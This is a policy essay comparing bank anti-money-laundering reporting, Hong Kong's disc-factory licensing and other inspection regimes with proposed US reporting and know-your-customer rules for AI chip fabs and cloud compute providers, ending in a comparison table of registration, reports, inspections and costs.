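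In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, published a survey of 19 banks. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the typical bank that kept track, 4% of reports led to a follow-up question from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 600 led to such a question. The banks spent $2.4 billion on this and their other anti-money-laundering work.

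The 4% figure understates how useful bank reports are, because police can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The tax agency's criminal investigators said in 2023 that more than 83% of the cases they had recommended for prosecution over three years involved a main suspect with a related bank report. That figure overstates their usefulness, since a report may have added nothing to the case. The GAO measured the use of cash reports more directly and found that law enforcement had looked at only about 5% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. Bank reports clearly help some investigations, but most are probably never read.

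Banks file so many because a needless report costs them little and a missing one can cost a fortune. The economist Előd Takáts described the problem as "crying wolf". Put simply, a company protects itself by reporting a customer whenever:

*probability that the customer is guilty* × *fine for not reporting* > *cost of the report*

Suppose a cloud provider faced a fine of $1 million, the daily maximum in S.5616, and a report took ten hours at $118 an hour. The provider would save money on average by reporting any customer with more than about a one-in-850 chance of being guilty. Nearly everyone it reported would be innocent, and a higher fine would make the reports even less informative.

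Fines for banks are high. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion after failing to monitor 92% of its transactions by volume over six years. Federal examiners visit banks every 12 to 18 months and review their anti-money-laundering controls each time, but these inspections did not prevent such a large gap in TD Bank's monitoring.

A cloud rule could avoid most of the over-reporting by asking for facts instead of suspicions. A provider would know whether it had rented out more than 100 H100s, so it would gain nothing by filing extra reports to be safe. Factual reports can also go unread, as banks' cash reports show, but the $10,000 threshold for those dates from the 1970s and now catches a great many ordinary transactions. Heim and colleagues would concentrate on customers whose computing costs tens of millions of dollars or more, who are few enough for officials to read every report.

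Banks also drop customers who seem likely to bring more trouble than profit. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of companies that sent money to Somalia. It had handled most such transfers from the United States, and many Somali families relied on the money. A cloud provider might likewise turn away every customer with complicated ownership in Asia.

Compliance costs small banks the most relative to their size. In a 2020 GAO study of 11 banks, it took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Small cloud providers would probably spend a larger share than small banks, since their security audits alone could cost more than 2% of operating expenses.

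Banks can't easily look up who owns a corporate customer, and neither could a cloud provider. Congress ordered a national register of company owners in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. A provider trying to find the Chinese parent of a Delaware company would have to rely on the company's own documents.

### Disc factories

Governments have previously licensed factories that make information technology. In the 1990s, pirates in East Asia pressed huge numbers of illegal music and video discs. Hong Kong passed a law in 1998 that required disc factories to hold a licence, renewed at least every three years, and to mark every disc with a code. Customs officers could inspect the factories, and anyone who made discs without a licence risked two years in prison for a first offence. Hong Kong also controlled imports and exports of the machines that made the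 discs, much as governments now control exports of ASML's chipmaking machines.

The code came from a scheme that Philips and the record industry launched in 1994. One mark identified the machine that made the master copy and another identified the mould that pressed the disc, so investigators could trace a pirate disc to the plants that mastered and pressed it. A chip could carry similar marks identifying its fab and packager, at almost no cost. Some pirates scratched the codes off their moulds, and investigators then had to match discs to moulds by tiny flaws. TechInsights used a similar method on Huawei's processor.

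Hong Kong officials said that the number of shops selling pirate discs fell from about 1,000 to fewer than 100. The licences can't explain the whole fall, because raids on the shops must have helped too. Some of the pirates moved to nearby places with weaker rules, and Macau, Malaysia and Taiwan later passed disc laws of their own. Ukraine resisted for longer, and the United States put punitive tariffs on $75 million of its exports in 2002, then lifted them in 2005 after Ukraine tightened its law. BIS's threats against countries that tolerate evasion could work in the same way, but smugglers can move chips faster than the threats would take effect.

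By then the factories mattered less, because people could copy discs on home computers or download the music. Better algorithms weaken chip controls in a similar way, but more slowly. But a disc-pressing line fitted in an ordinary workshop and cost perhaps a million dollars. Nobody will be making advanced chips at home soon, so a register of fabs should stay useful for much longer.

California went further in 2011 and let police inspect disc factories without a warrant. The Supreme Court has since made it harder for an American chip regulator to get the same power. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to object first. A cloud provider's customer records are much like a guest register, so a law on inspecting them would be legally safer if it let the provider challenge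 a demand in front of a judge before complying.

### All the regimes side by side

Every older American regime in the table has regular inspections, but neither of the binding US rules for fabs and data centres does. The table uses official cost figures where they exist, but these measure different things, and the figures given in hours leave out most of the work of meeting each standard.

| Regime | Registration | Reports | Inspections | Security standard | Cost |
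|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material (IAEA) | Plans before construction | Monthly | About two a year per site | Left to each country | About €139,000 a site each year, to the agency |
| US power reactors | Licence for up to 40 years at first | Serious events, some within an hour | Resident inspectors | Armed guards | Over $5 million a year in fees |
| Chemical plants (OPCW) | Yearly declaration | Yearly | About once in 20 years | None | 2.5 to 11.9 hours a form |
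| Drug plants (FDA) | Yearly | Drug list twice a year, output yearly | About every 4.5 years | Mainly production quality | About 31 hours a plant, plus fees |
| Controlled drugs (DEA) | Yearly | Sales at least quarterly | About every three years | Safes or vaults, with alarms | $3,699 a year in fees |
| Pathogen laboratories | Every three years | Each transfer, loss or change | About every 14 months | Security plan and FBI checks | 15 to 39 hours a laboratory |
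| Banks | Charter | Suspicions within 30 days, large cash transactions within 15 | Every 12 to 18 months | Federal data-security guidelines | Under 1% to about 2% of operating expenses |
| Disc factories (Hong Kong) | Licence for up to three years | Code on every disc | Customs visits | None | Very little per disc |
| Foundry due diligence rule (in force) | None for fabs | Quarterly, on authorised designers | No schedule | None | About 570 hours a year, whole industry |
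| Remote access rule (in force) | None | Licence applications | No schedule | None | No official estimate |
| Validated end user programme (voluntary) | Application | Twice a year | On-site reviews | The applicant's own plan | About half an hour an application |
| BIS reporting proposal (dormant) | Notice of large clusters | Quarterly | None | Questions only | 5,000 hours a year, whole industry |
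| Cloud know-your-customer proposal (dormant) | None for sites | Yearly, and within 15 days for large training runs | No schedule | None | $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, whole industry |
| Draft international agreement (research) | Clusters above 16 H100s | At least every 90 days | Continuous monitoring, plus up to 20 challenge inspections a country each year | Monitoring only | No official estimate |
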